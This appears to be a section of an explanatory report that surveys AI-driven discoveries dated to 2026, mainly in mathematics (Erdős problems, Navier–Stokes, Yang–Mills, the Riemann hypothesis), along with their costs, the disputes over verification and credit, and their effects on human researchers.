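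The fall in research productivity is better evidence of what automated research would face, but only to the extent that harder problems caused it. Benjamin Jones estimated that researchers' late starts could explain nearly half of the decline in what each research worker contributed to productivity growth over the twentieth century. If he is right, automated research could avoid that part of the decline. It would still face any of the remaining decline that comes from harder problems.

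## What automated research has produced so far

Most of the discoveries credited to AI systems date from 2026 and are in mathematics. The main earlier success is AlphaFold. How much we can infer from these results about fully automated research depends on how much of the work people still did. People may have chosen the problem, supplied the data or the main idea, or checked the answer, and any of these steps could become a bottleneck.

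### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and what it does depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years, so biochemists had tried for about 50 years to predict shapes from the order of the amino acids. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the project, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, only about four years after that result.

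People chose this problem and agreed it mattered long before DeepMind existed. They also ran the test, a regular competition in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures, far more than any biochemist could study. Optimists can point to that scale, and sceptics to the program's dependence on experimenters, who had been adding structures to a public database since 1971. Few fields have such a large and consistent record. In a field without one, somebody may have to collect the data before an AI system can learn from it.

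### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

One would expect automated research to succeed early in mathematics. Mathematicians don't need laboratory data, and a computer can check proofs written in a language such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

Epoch AI tested AI models on problems associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean.

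According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made less systematic attempts with Astra, often spending more money. The table covers all attempts with Astra.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
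| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | |

The first run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. This resembles fishing out on a small scale, because Astra solved the same two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others, so further spending produced few new solutions. But some of that money went on solving the same problems again, which exaggerates the rise in cost per problem.

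The limit was partly specific to Astra. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many by a newer OpenAI model. Epoch counts all solutions, whether or not they used AI, so 17 is not that model's score.

Requiring a proof in Lean also makes the test harder than finding a written proof. In May an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

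### The Navier–Stokes equations

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

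Most of what is known about how OpenAI found the proof comes from its own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company's researchers chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of AI agents, systems that can use tools and work through a long task. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, so the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

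The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first ones started. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked a total of about 880,000 hours, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but the total shows that a fast result can still take a lot of work. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

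People were already close to a solution. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a version of the problem without viscosity but with an outside force. They had used AI tools too, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, its researchers learned where to look from the rumour, and a fully automated system would have to get that information another way.

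Few mathematicians doubt the result, because the Lean code passed its checks. But a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed in October that the code doesn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute, whose rules call for a long review, described the problem only as "apparently" solved.

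Specialists had learned little from the proof by late September. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that the speed can become infinite even without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that nobody outside the team had checked it.

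### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower if some of the proofs fail.

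OpenAI says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of its chatbot. It also told journalists that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

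About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, so most of the checking was left to people. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that isn't an error rate, since specialists can hardly have read most of the others by then. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted on the release said its involvement didn't mean it had validated the results.

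The subjects ranged from number theory and geometry to logic and computer science. No mathematician today could do research in all of them, so the release is some of the best evidence so far that AI can avoid specializing as narrowly as humans do. It is weaker evidence that AI can connect distant fields, because a model could solve problems in ten subjects using only each subject's own methods.

It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found some problems so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to take over a stage of research that many people expected to remain human. Outsiders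 can't tell without the prompts, which OpenAI hasn't published.

Opinions of the work vary widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Both could be right, because a badly written paper can contain an important result, but bad writing makes it harder for specialists to tell which results are important.

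### Building on earlier ideas

Several of the results rely heavily on ideas that people had already published. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

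A proof about Yang–Mills theory shows what AI can add to such ideas. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the first part.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

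The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious barrier. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the problem stayed open because too few people could do the work, not because the necessary ideas were missing. Copies of an AI model could make up for that kind of shortage.

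Witten called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He thinks solving the mass gap problem would matter more to them, but guesses that a solution is far off because AI has no comparable earlier work to build on. The problem is therefore a useful test of whether AI can succeed without such work, though a single failure wouldn't prove much.

### The Riemann hypothesis

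The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the places where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The next day the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind its main library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal proof is about 17 million lines long.

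Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude then supplied key steps he had not mastered, and that he warned his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Claude took the place of the partners that specialists need in Benjamin Jones's model, so Alpöge could go well beyond his own expertise.

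Maynard was "super excited" about the proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understood it. The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, whose rules predate such systems.

The proof also changes how to judge a result from the October release, the claim by OpenAI's model that the zeta function has no zeros in a region where the hypothesis also rules them out. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who proved this would have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If the November proof is correct, the October claim is true whether or not its own argument works. The October result had also been the best of its kind for only about six weeks, so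 anyone who ranks discoveries by how long they stay important may have to judge such results differently.

### Effects on human researchers

The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may be because mathematicians became more willing to admit using it.

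The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that people will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. Buckmaster says OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish before he was happy with his paper. If people hide unfinished work, AI systems will also have fewer human ideas to build on.

Evidence from other sciences covers a much longer period. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.6%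 smaller range of topics across science, and with scientists engaging 22% less with one another's work.

One explanation is that AI attracts people to subjects with plenty of data, as AlphaFold's history suggests. The comparison doesn't show that AI made anyone more productive, since ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first. Most of the papers used AI as a tool for one part of a project, but a system that chooses its own problems could widen the range of topics or narrow it further.

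### Too early for a trend

The main mathematical results appeared between May and November 2026, too recently for disruption scores or prizes to show how they compare with earlier discoveries.

Counting solved problems is faster but could mislead, because mathematicians had been collecting unsolved problems for more than a century. Suppose a new model can solve 1,000 of them, plus 50 of the new problems people pose each year. It might solve 1,000 problems in its first year and 50 in each year after that, so counting only the first year would overestimate the lasting rate of discovery twentyfold. Better models would bring more of the old problems within reach and could keep the count high for some time. To measure the lasting rate, researchers could separately count problems posed after 2026, including those that AI systems tried and failed to solve.
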